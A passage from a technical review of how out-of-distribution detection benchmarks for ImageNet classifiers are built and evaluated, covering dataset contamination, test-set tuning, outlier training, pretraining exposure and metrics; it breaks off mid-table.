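ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings in a hierarchy. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) uses distances in this hierarchy to choose new classes for the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with classes close to the known ones in SSB-hard and distant ones in SSB-easy. The paper aims to isolate semantic shift from low-level differences between datasets. Taking both known and new classes from ImageNet helps because all the images went through the same collection process.

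The method takes little effort because it needs only labels. But WordNet has gaps. For example, it doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore", so a program that follows the hierarchy would treat pictures of herbivores as new. Because of such label errors and known objects in the background, about half of the images in SSB-easy and two-fifths of those in SSB-hard show ID objects.

Distance in WordNet still predicts difficulty better than it appears to from the published scores, because contamination hides most of the gap between the easy and hard sets. With EVA02-L and the best of 21 detectors for each set, the FPR@95 is 30.0% on the full SSB-easy set and 33.1% on the full SSB-hard set. On the cleaned samples, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured 7.3% and 24.0%. The samples are small (151 and 208 images), but a gap of 17 points is too large to be chance.

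### Each detector's own hardest classes

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, measured difficulty with the detector itself. They started from ImageNet-21K and removed the 1,000 ID classes and anything above or below them in WordNet, such as "bear", because "brown bear" is an ID class. They also removed classes that usually appear together with an ID object, such as "pool table", because "pool ball" is an ID class. From each remaining class they kept 200 images, 150 for measuring difficulty and 50 for the test. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

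1. Compute the detector's average confidence on the 150 images of each class. High confidence means that the class is hard to detect.
2. Sort the classes from lowest to highest average confidence.
3. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list and keep 11 windows at evenly spaced percentiles, from level 0 (easiest) to level 10 (hardest).
4. Compute the AUROC at each level from the 50 test images per class.

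They did this for 525 ImageNet classifiers with MSP as the detector. At level 10, all of them performed close to chance. Most OOD classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so a class that is hard for one network may be easy for another. Replacing MSP with ODIN on one large vision transformer improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, a difference that an average across levels would hide.

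An example with invented numbers illustrates Zhang and colleagues' objection that each detector is then tested on different images. Suppose there are four new classes of equal size. Detector A wrongly accepts 10% of the images from three of them and 90% from the fourth, while detector B accepts 40% from each. When each detector is scored on its own hardest class, A has an error rate of 90% and B has 40%, so B looks much better. Over all four classes, A is better, with 30% against 40%. The method is good for finding out how badly a detector can fail, but two detectors should also be tested on the same images before anyone ranks them. Galil and colleagues avoided using one fixed set because of the selection bias that affects ImageNet-O.

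A second problem affects the hardest levels most. As with ImageNet-O, selecting by confidence favours contaminated classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found some in this collection, including "orange tree", even though "orange" is an ID class. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the near-chance performance at level 10.

### Looking at every image

For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues chose a small number of classes and checked them thoroughly. They took 35 classes from Species, seven from a food dataset and the rest from several other collections and websites. They used WordNet definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia to decide whether each class was really new, then looked at every image. Because nobody can keep 1,000 ID classes in mind, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image as a reminder. They removed images that contained ID objects,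 doubtful cases, and images that didn't show the new class at all, such as those of animal tracks. They did this work themselves rather than hiring annotators, so that they could research difficult cases and decide them consistently. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes.

NINCO's images have class labels, so researchers can see which classes a detector fails on. The best detector tested, Mahalanobis on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals (which networks often confuse with sea lions), 84% of the donuts (confused with bagels) and 73% of the chicken quesadillas (confused with burritos).

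In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues wanted many more classes and no change of image source. They also started from ImageNet-21K, but removed far more than Galil and colleagues did:

- They dropped all ID classes and everything above or below them in WordNet.
- They dropped every kind of organism, because WordNet mixes biological categories with everyday ones such as "herbivore".
- They replaced each ID class with the broadest category that still separates it from the other ID classes, and dropped everything in that category. If the only ID classes were dogs and vehicles, this would remove cats.
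- They spent 20 hours looking through the remaining classes and kept 637 that people could tell apart from the ID classes. This step removed "aqualung", for instance, because nearly all its photographs show a scuba diver, an ID class.
- They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images. The six-hour review allowed about two-thirds of a second per image if one person did it, so it can't have been as careful as NINCO's. ImageNet-OOD relies more on choosing safe classes. The drawback is that it contains no animals or plants, which are among the hardest new classes in NINCO.

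A test with untrained networks suggests that the common image source helps. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks haven't learned any classes, so the AUROC should be 50%. It was close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but above 50% on strongly blurred ImageNet images and below 50% on noisy ones, where the detectors' scores depended on low-level image properties. Any designer could run this check on a new test set with little compute.

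The choice between the two kinds of set can change a paper's conclusions. On average across 13 convolutional networks, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, and a version of ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM only matched MSP, and ASH was 0.3 points worse. Yang and colleagues think the earlier gains came partly from covariate shift. That is plausible, but the two sets also contain different classes, so this comparison alone can't prove it.

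### Splitting one dataset in two

A designer can also avoid a change of source by splitting the classes of one dataset into an ID half and an OOD half. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) did this with ImageNet-1K in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They grouped its 1,000 classes under 558 parent concepts and split the classes within each group, so that "dalmatian" is ID and "Great Pyrenees", another dog breed, is OOD. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-X, has 500 classes and 25,000 test images in each half.

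Some classes have no close relative in the other half. The 1,000 classes have 558 parents, so at least 116 parents must have only one class. The split is also by label, so it doesn't remove photographs that show objects from both halves. The benchmark can't test an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has learned all 1,000 classes. It suits detectors based on CLIP, which only need a list of the class names that count as known.

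Two companion benchmarks add covariate shift. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, so that drawings and corrupted images appear in both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets and a detector can't succeed by rejecting an unusual style. Wilds-FS-X uses camera-trap photographs of wildlife and satellite images of buildings and land use. Its covariate shift comes from new camera locations and later years, and its classes are split at random.

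Nine CLIP-based methods ranked differently on these tests:

| Method | iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O | ImageNet-X | Camera traps | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 74.3% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 72.2% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 77.1% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 81.0% | 57.6% | 56.3% |

The figures are AUROCs. MCM is MSP applied to CLIP's similarity scores, and the other three use extra prompts or labels to represent what an image is not. NegPrompt was the best of the nine methods on ImageNet-X and the worst on the camera-trap images. Adding covariate shift to ImageNet-X lowered every score but barely changed the methods' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

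An AUROC of 53% on the satellite images may reflect the backbone more than the detector. Without further training, CLIP classified only about 20% of the known satellite images correctly, and a backbone that can't tell the known classes apart has little chance of recognising a new one.

### Photographing objects for the purpose

All these methods reuse photographs taken for other purposes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) instead took new ones for *ICONIC-444*, using a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. Objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue background. The team ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine between runs and photographed each object only once. They then used classifiers to flag suspicious images for a manual check. The dataset has more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes, of which 387 are food.

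Because the team knew what went into the machine, a picture of gravel is very unlikely to contain an almond. They could also decide how fine the distinctions should be. There are four tasks, in which the ID classes are seven kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 kinds of undamaged food. Other food is near-OOD, and things like glass and stones are far-OOD. Images from public datasets such as ImageNet form a third group, "extreme-OOD", and computer-generated images form a fourth.

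The networks classified the known classes with 93% to 96% accuracy, but most detectors did badly. Averaged over the tasks and two types of network, MSP had an FPR@95 of 69% on near-OOD images and 57% even on extreme-OOD images. The best detector, GRAM, which uses activations from throughout the network, had 36% on near-OOD images and 0% on extreme-OOD images. In the almond task, however, it accepted 91% of the wood pellets and 58% of the cigarette butts.

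Such control requires special equipment, and the dataset covers a narrow part of the world. ASH is the best post-hoc detector on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, but its two versions ranked 17th and 21st out of 22 on this dataset. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform images of single objects favour detectors that use features. There might also be a small artefact, because the team cropped images to between 256 and 1,024 pixels depending on the expected size of the objects in a class, and later resized them all to the same size. An image's scale or sharpness could therefore reveal something about its class.

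### Black frames and other unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues supplement NINCO with 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a system could receive if its camera fails or something covers the lens. They call these "OOD unit-tests", after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of that test's 400 images. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because a mean over many classes could hide a total failure on black frames.

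Mahalanobis, its relative version and ViM are among the best detectors on natural images, but each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis did well on NINCO but accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while MSP on the same network accepted none of them. ViM on a vision transformer rejected all the black images but accepted all the white ones.

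Unit tests are easy to make, and nobody can dispute their labels. But passing them shows little about how a detector handles harder images, since MSP does well on plain frames and is mediocre on NINCO. Unit tests work best as a minimum requirement.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues published a test set built from mistakes in ImageNet. The ReImageNet project had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images and left 2,597 without a class. It marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 as "uncertain". Some of the 2,597 images might show things outside the 1,000 classes, even though they came from the ID test set.

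Reviewers had five kinds of evidence for each image: a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model found most similar, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. The review had three stages:

1. Two annotators independently marked each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To mark it as OOD, they had to name the object and find no ID object anywhere in the picture.
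2. If they agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. Unless all three reached agreement, the image counted as ambiguous.

| ReImageNet's mark | Images | Confirmed OOD | Shows an ID class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1k class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Of the images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside ImageNet, 42% turned out to show an in-distribution class, so one round of human review isn't enough for images this difficult.

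The 655 confirmed images cover 522 classes. They include a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray", a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one, and a cloudy sky labelled "wool". All of them went through ImageNet's own collection process, so a detector can't exploit a change of source. The researchers also removed the ambiguous images from the ID side of the test, which left 48,365 images that a detector should accept.

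The next table shows the lowest FPR@95 among the 21 detectors for a standard ResNet-50 and for EVA02-L.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

None of the 30 classifiers they tried did better than 64.4% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

#### What happens when the detector knows the names

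Vision-language models can use a different kind of detector. They compare an image with written labels, so a researcher can add names of things that are not ID classes. The NegLabel score is the share of an image's total similarity that belongs to the ID names:

s(x) = A / (A + B)

A is the sum of exp(similarity / 0.01) over the ID names, and B is the same sum over the added names. A low score marks an image as OOD. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.25 to one ID name, 0.23 to one added name and negligible similarity to the rest. B is then e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times A, and the score is 88%. If the list also contains "Denison barb", with a similarity of 0.30, that name alone adds e⁵ ≈ 148 times A to B, and the score drops below 1%.

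These are the results for SigLIP2-g, the strongest of the eight vision-language models:

| Added names | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet terms unlike the ID classes | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 names of similar things, generated by GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| The true names of the 522 OOD classes | 6.0% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the model's image features are good enough and that the missing names are the bottleneck. The 6.0% shows that the features contain the necessary information, but no deployed system would have a list with exactly the right 522 names, and a list long enough to cover everything would also contain names that match ID images. When the researchers extended the generated list to all the names they had, about 74 per ID class, the average FPR@95 over the eight models rose from about 59% to 60.9%. So longer lists alone probably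 won't close the gap. The 51.3% might also be slightly too low, because GPT-5.4 generated the names and had also helped the annotators name the images.

### Are the older test sets saturated?

A test set is saturated when good detectors score so close to perfect that it can't separate them. iNaturalist is saturated when detectors use EVA02-L. The best detector misses only about 120 of the 10,000 images, so a new method can improve on it by almost nothing. OpenImage-O is nearly saturated too. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD still leave room for improvement, although much less than the ResNet-50 results suggest.

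Saturation therefore depends on the backbone as well as the test set. A paper that uses a ResNet-50 can still report large gains on iNaturalist, but those gains may be of no use to someone who can switch to a better network.

A harder test doesn't necessarily separate detectors better. On Fi-ImageNet-1k with EVA02-L, MSP has an FPR@95 of 70.5%. The best of the other 20 detectors improves on it by only 5.5 points, and with 655 images the sampling error is a few points. The set is therefore more useful for showing that current detectors fail than for identifying the best one.

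### Does selecting for difficulty make a test unrepresentative?

A score on Fi-ImageNet-1k is misleading if readers take it as an estimate of how often a system will fail. Its 655 images are 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, and they are there because people mislabelled them. If 99% of a system's OOD inputs were like iNaturalist and 1% were like Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L with the best detector for each kind would accept about 1.8% of them. With an even mix, it would accept 33%. An operator can't learn from either test set which mix to expect.

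The difficulty of Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard to interpret because ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes. At the same rate, about 17,000 of the 1.28 million training images would be mislabelled, including diesel locomotives labelled as electric ones. A classifier that accepts a diesel locomotive may only be reproducing the labels it was trained on. The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k show new classes, but they come from the ID dataset itself. Detectors do distinguish them from ordinary ID images to some extent, accepting 65% of them compared with 95% of ordinary ID images.

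Still, a difficult set is useful for finding failures, and its fairness depends on how designers select the images. ImageNet-O's designers chose images that fooled one ResNet-50, and all the other classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested did better on the set than a ResNet-50 did. Fi-ImageNet-1k starts from human mistakes, so it doesn't single out one detector in the same way. The level of difficulty may not matter much for comparing backbones, because Galil and colleagues found that the best classifiers stayed roughly the same across levels as long as the score was the same. It does matter for comparing detectors, as ODIN's uneven gains show, so a paper about a new detector should report results on an easy and a hard set side by side.

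### Should experts' distinctions bind a detector?

Viceroy butterflies look almost exactly like monarchs, which are an ImageNet class, but an expert can recognise a viceroy by the black line across its hindwing. Each of the 525 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. The researchers keep such species in the test by default because they are biologically different, but users can exclude them. They offer the same choice for man-made objects that look alike, such as cue balls and ping-pong balls.

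Whether the distinction should count depends partly on whether the image contains enough information to make it. If a classifier trained on both classes can't tell them apart, a detector that has never seen one of them shouldn't lose points for accepting it. A vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has a "fur seal" class, correctly identified 92% of the fur seals in NINCO, so those images do contain enough information. The same is true of the wheat varieties in ICONIC-444, which a ResNet-18 told apart with 95% accuracy.

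How fine a distinction the detector should make also depends on the use. Someone counting butterfly species needs it to reject viceroys, while someone sorting holiday photographs probably doesn't care. A general test set can't suit every use, but it can label the fine distinctions so that users can leave them out. Rozumnyi and colleagues did this for the 358 images that show a close relative of the original class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. Averaged over the eight vision-language models, MCM accepted 83.1% of those images and 75.6% of the other 297, so most of the difficulty would remain if a user dropped all 358.

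## What data may a detector see before it is tested?

Information about the test can reach a detector if researchers tune its settings on OOD data, train the network on OOD images, or start from a network pretrained on the "unknown" classes. Benchmark designers can simply forbid tuning on the test data. The other two cases are harder, because a detector can learn to recognise the dataset that OOD images come from, even when the test contains new images and classes.

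### Tuning on the test data

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, used an OOD dataset to set the detector's temperature, its threshold and the size of its adjustment to the image. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the search tried 21 adjustment sizes on an even mix of ID and OOD images and was repeated for each OOD dataset. A benchmark with five OOD datasets could therefore test five differently tuned versions of the detector.

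The full method in the 2018 Mahalanobis paper combines scores from several network layers, with one weight per layer. Lee and Kang explain that a regression on ID and OOD images sets these weights, so each OOD dataset has its own weights. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) reports that most methods at the time were tuned on samples from the same OOD dataset they were tested on.

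Choosing a detector's settings separately for each test dataset inflates its results. Suppose a detector has one setting with two possible values. Value A gives an AUROC of 95% on house numbers and 85% on textures, and value B gives 90% and 92%. A researcher who picks the better value for each dataset reports an average of 93.5%. A user has to choose one value for all inputs, and gets an average of 90% or 91%.

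### Shafaei's third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a protocol with three datasets, which they called OD-test:

1. Train the model on an ID dataset.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings so that it separates the ID data from one OOD dataset.
3. Measure its accuracy on the ID test images and a different OOD dataset, with both groups counting equally.
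4. Repeat this for every possible combination of datasets and average the results.

They ran each method on 308 such triplets and compared the results with the usual two-dataset test on 46 pairs. The two-dataset test generally overstated accuracy the most for methods with the most freedom to fit the OOD data. The clearest case was a plain binary classifier trained to tell the ID dataset from one OOD dataset. It was almost perfect at that, but its average accuracy dropped to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing gives 50%. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

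Some of the drop may come from the threshold. A detector can rank the images of the third dataset well and still have a threshold in the wrong place, which lowers accuracy but not AUROC. Users need a threshold, so a misplaced one is a real failure, but it makes the figures hard to compare with AUROCs in other papers.

A new dataset also doesn't guarantee new classes. Shafaei and colleagues recommend OOD datasets that share no labels, but their count of 308 triplets equals the number you get if any two of the remaining OOD datasets can be combined. That would include tuning on CIFAR-10 and testing on STL-10, which share nine classes.

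### OpenOOD's validation set

OpenOOD v1.5 provides an OOD validation set whose classes don't appear in the OOD test data, and its software picks the detector setting with the highest AUROC on that set. The validation images come from the 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks, and for ImageNet they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

Both of these datasets also supply test images. The test images show new classes but come from the same source, so a detector tuned on OpenImage-O photographs is partly scored on other OpenImage-O photographs. Whether this matters depends on how much a detector can learn about a source, which Lee and Kang measured in October 2026.

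### Measuring the inflation

Lee and Kang fitted detectors under two protocols and tested them on the same images. They split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves tₐ and t_b. In the "within" protocol, the detector is fitted on A and tₐ:

w(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting on A and tₐ

This is the ordinary check, in which the test images are new but come from a familiar dataset. Under dataset hold-out, the fit gets the first halves of all the other OOD datasets and nothing from t:

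h(t) = AUROC on B and t_b, after fitting on A and uₐ for every u ≠ t

The inflation is the mean gap over the set T of OOD datasets:

I = (1/|T|) Σₜ (w(t) − h(t))

They used OpenOOD's five OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K with 11 public backbones, and its six for CIFAR-100 with six architectures, each trained three times. As a baseline they needed a good score with nothing to tune, so they made one, called VarRatio:

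S(x) = log(distance to the nearest class) − log(variance of the distances to all classes)

The distances are Mahalanobis distances. The score is high for an image that is far from every class by roughly the same amount.

The other detectors in the table fit progressively more. The one-constant detector subtracts the variance, weighted by the constant, from the nearest distance. The 13 summary numbers include the nearest distance and the gap between the top two logits. Whitened features are the network's features rescaled so that ID images scatter equally in every direction around their class means. All figures are AUROCs in per cent.

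| What the detector fits on OOD data | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, tuned on the dataset being tested | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary numbers | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear fit on whitened features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
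| Small neural network on whitened features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on whitened features appears to improve on VarRatio by 9.8 points, but the gain is only 2.5 points when the test dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, it appears to gain 13.7 points but scores 6.1 points below VarRatio on a new dataset, so a user would do better without the fit.

The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the same linear fit has an FPR@95 of 5.0% under the within protocol and 35.3% under hold-out. On CIFAR-100, its FPR@95 rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

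### Why the fit learns the dataset

Suppose the OOD images are all of plants. Many will resemble ID classes such as "daisy", so a detector fitted to half of them can do well by treating anything near "daisy" as suspicious. This rule works just as well on the other half, so splitting the dataset doesn't reveal the problem. The rule doesn't help detect photographs of woven fabric, and it makes the detector reject real daisies.

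Lee and Kang tested this explanation by varying only whether the inputs to a linear fit identified which class an image was near. The inputs were the image's distances to all the classes and the length of its feature vector. In one version the distances were in class order. In the other they were sorted from smallest to largest, which kept the same numbers but removed the information about which class each belonged to. The inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with the distances in class order, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 when they were sorted. It was higher with class order on all 17 backbones.

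The number of fitted parameters mattered much less. Replacing the linear fit on the 13 summary numbers with larger and larger neural networks, up to about 540,000 parameters, raised the inflation on ImageNet from 1.9 to 3.6 points. The hold-out AUROC fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%. So the inflation isn't ordinary overfitting, and more images from the same dataset wouldn't remove it.

For linear fits there is also a formula. Let Δₜ be the arrow from the average ID features to the average features of OOD dataset t. A fit that sees t points along that arrow, while a fit that sees only the other datasets points along their average arrow. If θₜ is the angle between the two, then

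loss of separation = ‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θₜ)

Separation means the distance between the average ID score and the average OOD score, in standard deviations. An arrow of length 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 92%. With a cosine of 0.9, the separation falls to 1.8 and the AUROC to 90%, and with a cosine of 0.4, they fall to 0.8 and 71%. These cosines are close to the averages measured on ImageNet, which were 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. The formula assumes that ID and OOD features scatter in the same way, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

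The size of the inflation depends on the benchmark, including how many OOD datasets the fit uses and which one is held out. With the class-ordered distances on ImageNet, the inflation was 13.7 points when the fit used one other OOD dataset and 8.3 when it used four, and it was still falling as datasets were added. A fit on fifty varied datasets might transfer much better. For the linear fit on whitened features, the inflation was 15.1 points with SSB-hard held out and 2.8 with OpenImage-O held out.

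### How much tuning is safe?

Lee and Kang found that one kind of tuning, the kind OpenOOD provides for, did not inflate scores. When they chose the single constant on the designated validation set, the AUROC on ImageNet was 89.40%, compared with 89.41% when they chose it on the other test datasets. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.74% and 80.73%.

This result is partly due to the design of the comparison. The validation set comes from one of the five test datasets for ImageNet and one of the six for CIFAR-100, so for all the others the constant was already chosen on a different dataset. The finding is still useful because it shows that a constant picked on OpenImage-O or Tiny ImageNet alone works about as well on the other datasets as one picked on several. But it covers only one constant in one kind of detector, and tuning that constant gained little. VarRatio, which has no constant, is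 0.3 points worse on ImageNet and 0.1 points better on CIFAR-100.

A reasonable rule would let researchers choose a single constant on the designated validation set, but require a dataset hold-out result for anything fitted more freely on OOD data. Lee and Kang make the same distinction. The hold-out test takes one extra pass for a post-hoc detector, since the backbone stays the same. Benchmarks could also remove the remaining doubt about OpenOOD's validation sets by taking validation images from a source that isn't in the test.

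Tuning on the test data is acceptable when it helps only a new detector's competitors. Lee and Kang gave four older detectors, including KNN and ViM, the constants that worked best on the test sets. Their own detector, VarRatio, still had the highest average AUROC on both benchmarks, which is stronger evidence than beating competitors that were tuned badly without the test data. The older detectors' results are upper limits, so other papers shouldn't copy them as ordinary scores.

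### Training on outliers

Some methods use OOD images to train the network itself. Outlier Exposure, which teaches the classifier to be unsure about them, is the best known. If the training outliers and the test images share classes, the task becomes ordinary classification with one extra label. OpenOOD's first version had this fault. Zhang and colleagues admit that its outlier training classes overlapped with the test classes, which "silently" made the task trivial. (A known class labelled as OOD, as with the Tobacco memos, is the reverse mistake and usually lowers the score.)

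Version 1.5 requires training outliers to come from different classes than the test outliers. For the CIFAR benchmarks, its developers took the 800 ImageNet classes that aren't in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet to remove 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 classes form a training outlier set called TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers come from the other 800 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-1K has no training outlier set because the developers found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test data.

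Outlier Exposure gains most where the test resembles its training outliers:

| ID data | MSP, near / far | Outlier Exposure, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 94.82 / 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 88.30 / 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.84 / 89.02 |

On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure's near-OOD AUROC is 8 points above MSP's and the highest of any method. On far-OOD data, it beats MSP by less than 4 points and falls behind methods that use no outliers, such as RMDS (82.92%) and Generalized ODIN (G-ODIN, 85.67%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure is worse than MSP on far-OOD data.

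Similarity is a plausible explanation, but the near-OOD figure averages Tiny ImageNet with CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether most of the gain came from Tiny ImageNet, as it should if similarity is responsible. Results with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset also complicate the explanation, because Outlier Exposure gains more than 5 points there on far-OOD data that look nothing like TIN-597. Training on outliers isn't sufficient by itself either, since MCD and UDG also do so but score 77.07% and 78.02% on the near-OOD group for CIFAR-100, below plain MSP.

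Training outliers and test datasets should therefore at least have no classes in common. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet meet this requirement, but both consist of ImageNet photographs, and Lee and Kang's results suggest that a network could learn something about that shared source. They tested only post-hoc detectors, so their results don't show how large the effect is when the whole network trains on outliers. Researchers who study outlier training could measure this by reporting results on test datasets from the same source as the outliers separately from the rest. Shafaei and colleagues advise anyone who trains on outliers in practice to use as varied a set as possible.

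### Has the backbone already seen the unknown classes?

Many current backbones are trained on far more than the ID data. Krumpl and colleagues point out that ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, which developers often use for pretraining. A network may therefore have trained on labeled images of the supposedly unknown classes before it was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues argue that this can inflate results, but they didn't measure the effect. The same objection applies to SSB-hard.

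OpenOOD's protocol requires the classifier to train on the ID training images, but a footnote exempts foundation models, which are large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2's advantage over an ordinary classifier could therefore come from better features in general, from having seen images of the test classes, or from both.

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for signs of this in NINCO. They split its 64 classes by whether each belongs to an ImageNet-21K class, and compared networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. If exposure explained the benefit, pretraining should help mainly with the overlapping classes. They noticed "no substantially different changes" between the two groups.

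Their published results include six architectures in both versions. The table, calculated from those results, shows by how many percentage points pretraining lowers FPR@95 on average.

| Detector | Classes in ImageNet-21K | Classes not in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 10.4 | 17.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 12.2 | 13.8 |

Pretraining helps a lot with classes that ImageNet-21K doesn't contain, so exposure can't be the whole explanation. With Mahalanobis, it helps more with those classes than with the overlapping ones. With MSP, it helps more with the overlapping classes on all six architectures, though by only half a point on one of them. Exposure would produce the MSP pattern, so the worry has some basis.

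The comparison is inconclusive because one group has only nine classes and the other has 55, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the classes also differ in difficulty. A class can also be missing from ImageNet-21K's labels and still appear in its photographs. A better experiment would pretrain the same network twice, with and without a set of classes, and use those classes as the OOD data.

#### Vision-language models

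The problem is worse for vision-language models, because they learn from huge numbers of captioned web images. CLIP has probably seen donuts, fur seals and most other things a benchmark could call unknown. But this doesn't guarantee good detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP without further training couldn't compete on NINCO with classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K.

The information given to a detector may matter at least as much as the data its model has seen. In the Fi-ImageNet-1k tests, supplying the true names of the unknown classes removed most of the errors. But neither those tests nor the CLIP benchmarks of Noda and colleagues compared a model that had seen the unknown classes with one that hadn't, so they don't directly measure the effect of exposure.

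The Fi-ImageNet-1k result does point to another leak. Someone who writes a list of extra names for a vision-language detector can choose names that happen to match the test classes. The list is a setting like any other, so researchers should finalize it before they look at the test, and publish it.

New photographs help with part of the problem. Models trained before ICONIC-444 was released cannot have seen its images, but pretrained models have already learned what almonds and wheat look like. The dataset is also now public, so later models may train on it.

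### Separate tracks or a ban?

A benchmark could ban all data except ID training data. This would make comparisons clean, and it is the right rule for a paper that claims a new scoring formula is better than an old one. But it would exclude the pretrained models that people deploy, and researchers would get no credit for finding good ways to use outliers. The rule would also be hard to enforce for models whose training data aren't public.

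Separate leaderboard tracks keep this information. Zhang and colleagues already group their results into post-hoc detectors, training methods without outlier data and training methods with it. A leaderboard could add a track for detectors fitted on several OOD datasets and rank them only by their hold-out results. Pretraining can occur in any track, so a label on each entry naming the backbone and its training data would work better than a separate track. The drawback of adding tracks is that each has fewer entries and papers have more chances to rank first in one.

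It makes sense to ban tuning on the test data, because no user could do the same. Researchers in domain generalisation, the related problem of making models work in new settings, already ask that papers disclaim such results. Separate tracks are better for methods that use outliers or pretraining, since both are available to users and the question is how well they carry over to new data.

Even with labels, entries that share a backbone aren't perfectly comparable. In the NINCO figures, pretraining helped MSP more on the classes in ImageNet-21K and helped Mahalanobis more on the others. If that pattern is real, the share of test classes seen in pretraining could change which detector looks better, even when both use the same network.

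## Which metrics and experimental details should a paper report?

A paper should report AUROC and an error rate at a threshold set on ID data, list both for every OOD dataset, and show how much they vary between training runs. Each common metric leaves out something that users need to know, and FPR@95 can refer to two different quantities. Retraining the same network with a different random seed can also change which detector ranks first.

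### What AUROC and FPR@95 leave out

AUROC is the share of OOD images that a detector catches, averaged over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. If an operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of ID images, 95% of that range is too high for the operator.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated the scores of nine imaginary detectors to show what the usual metrics miss. Two of them, A and B in this table, have the same AUROC:

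| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
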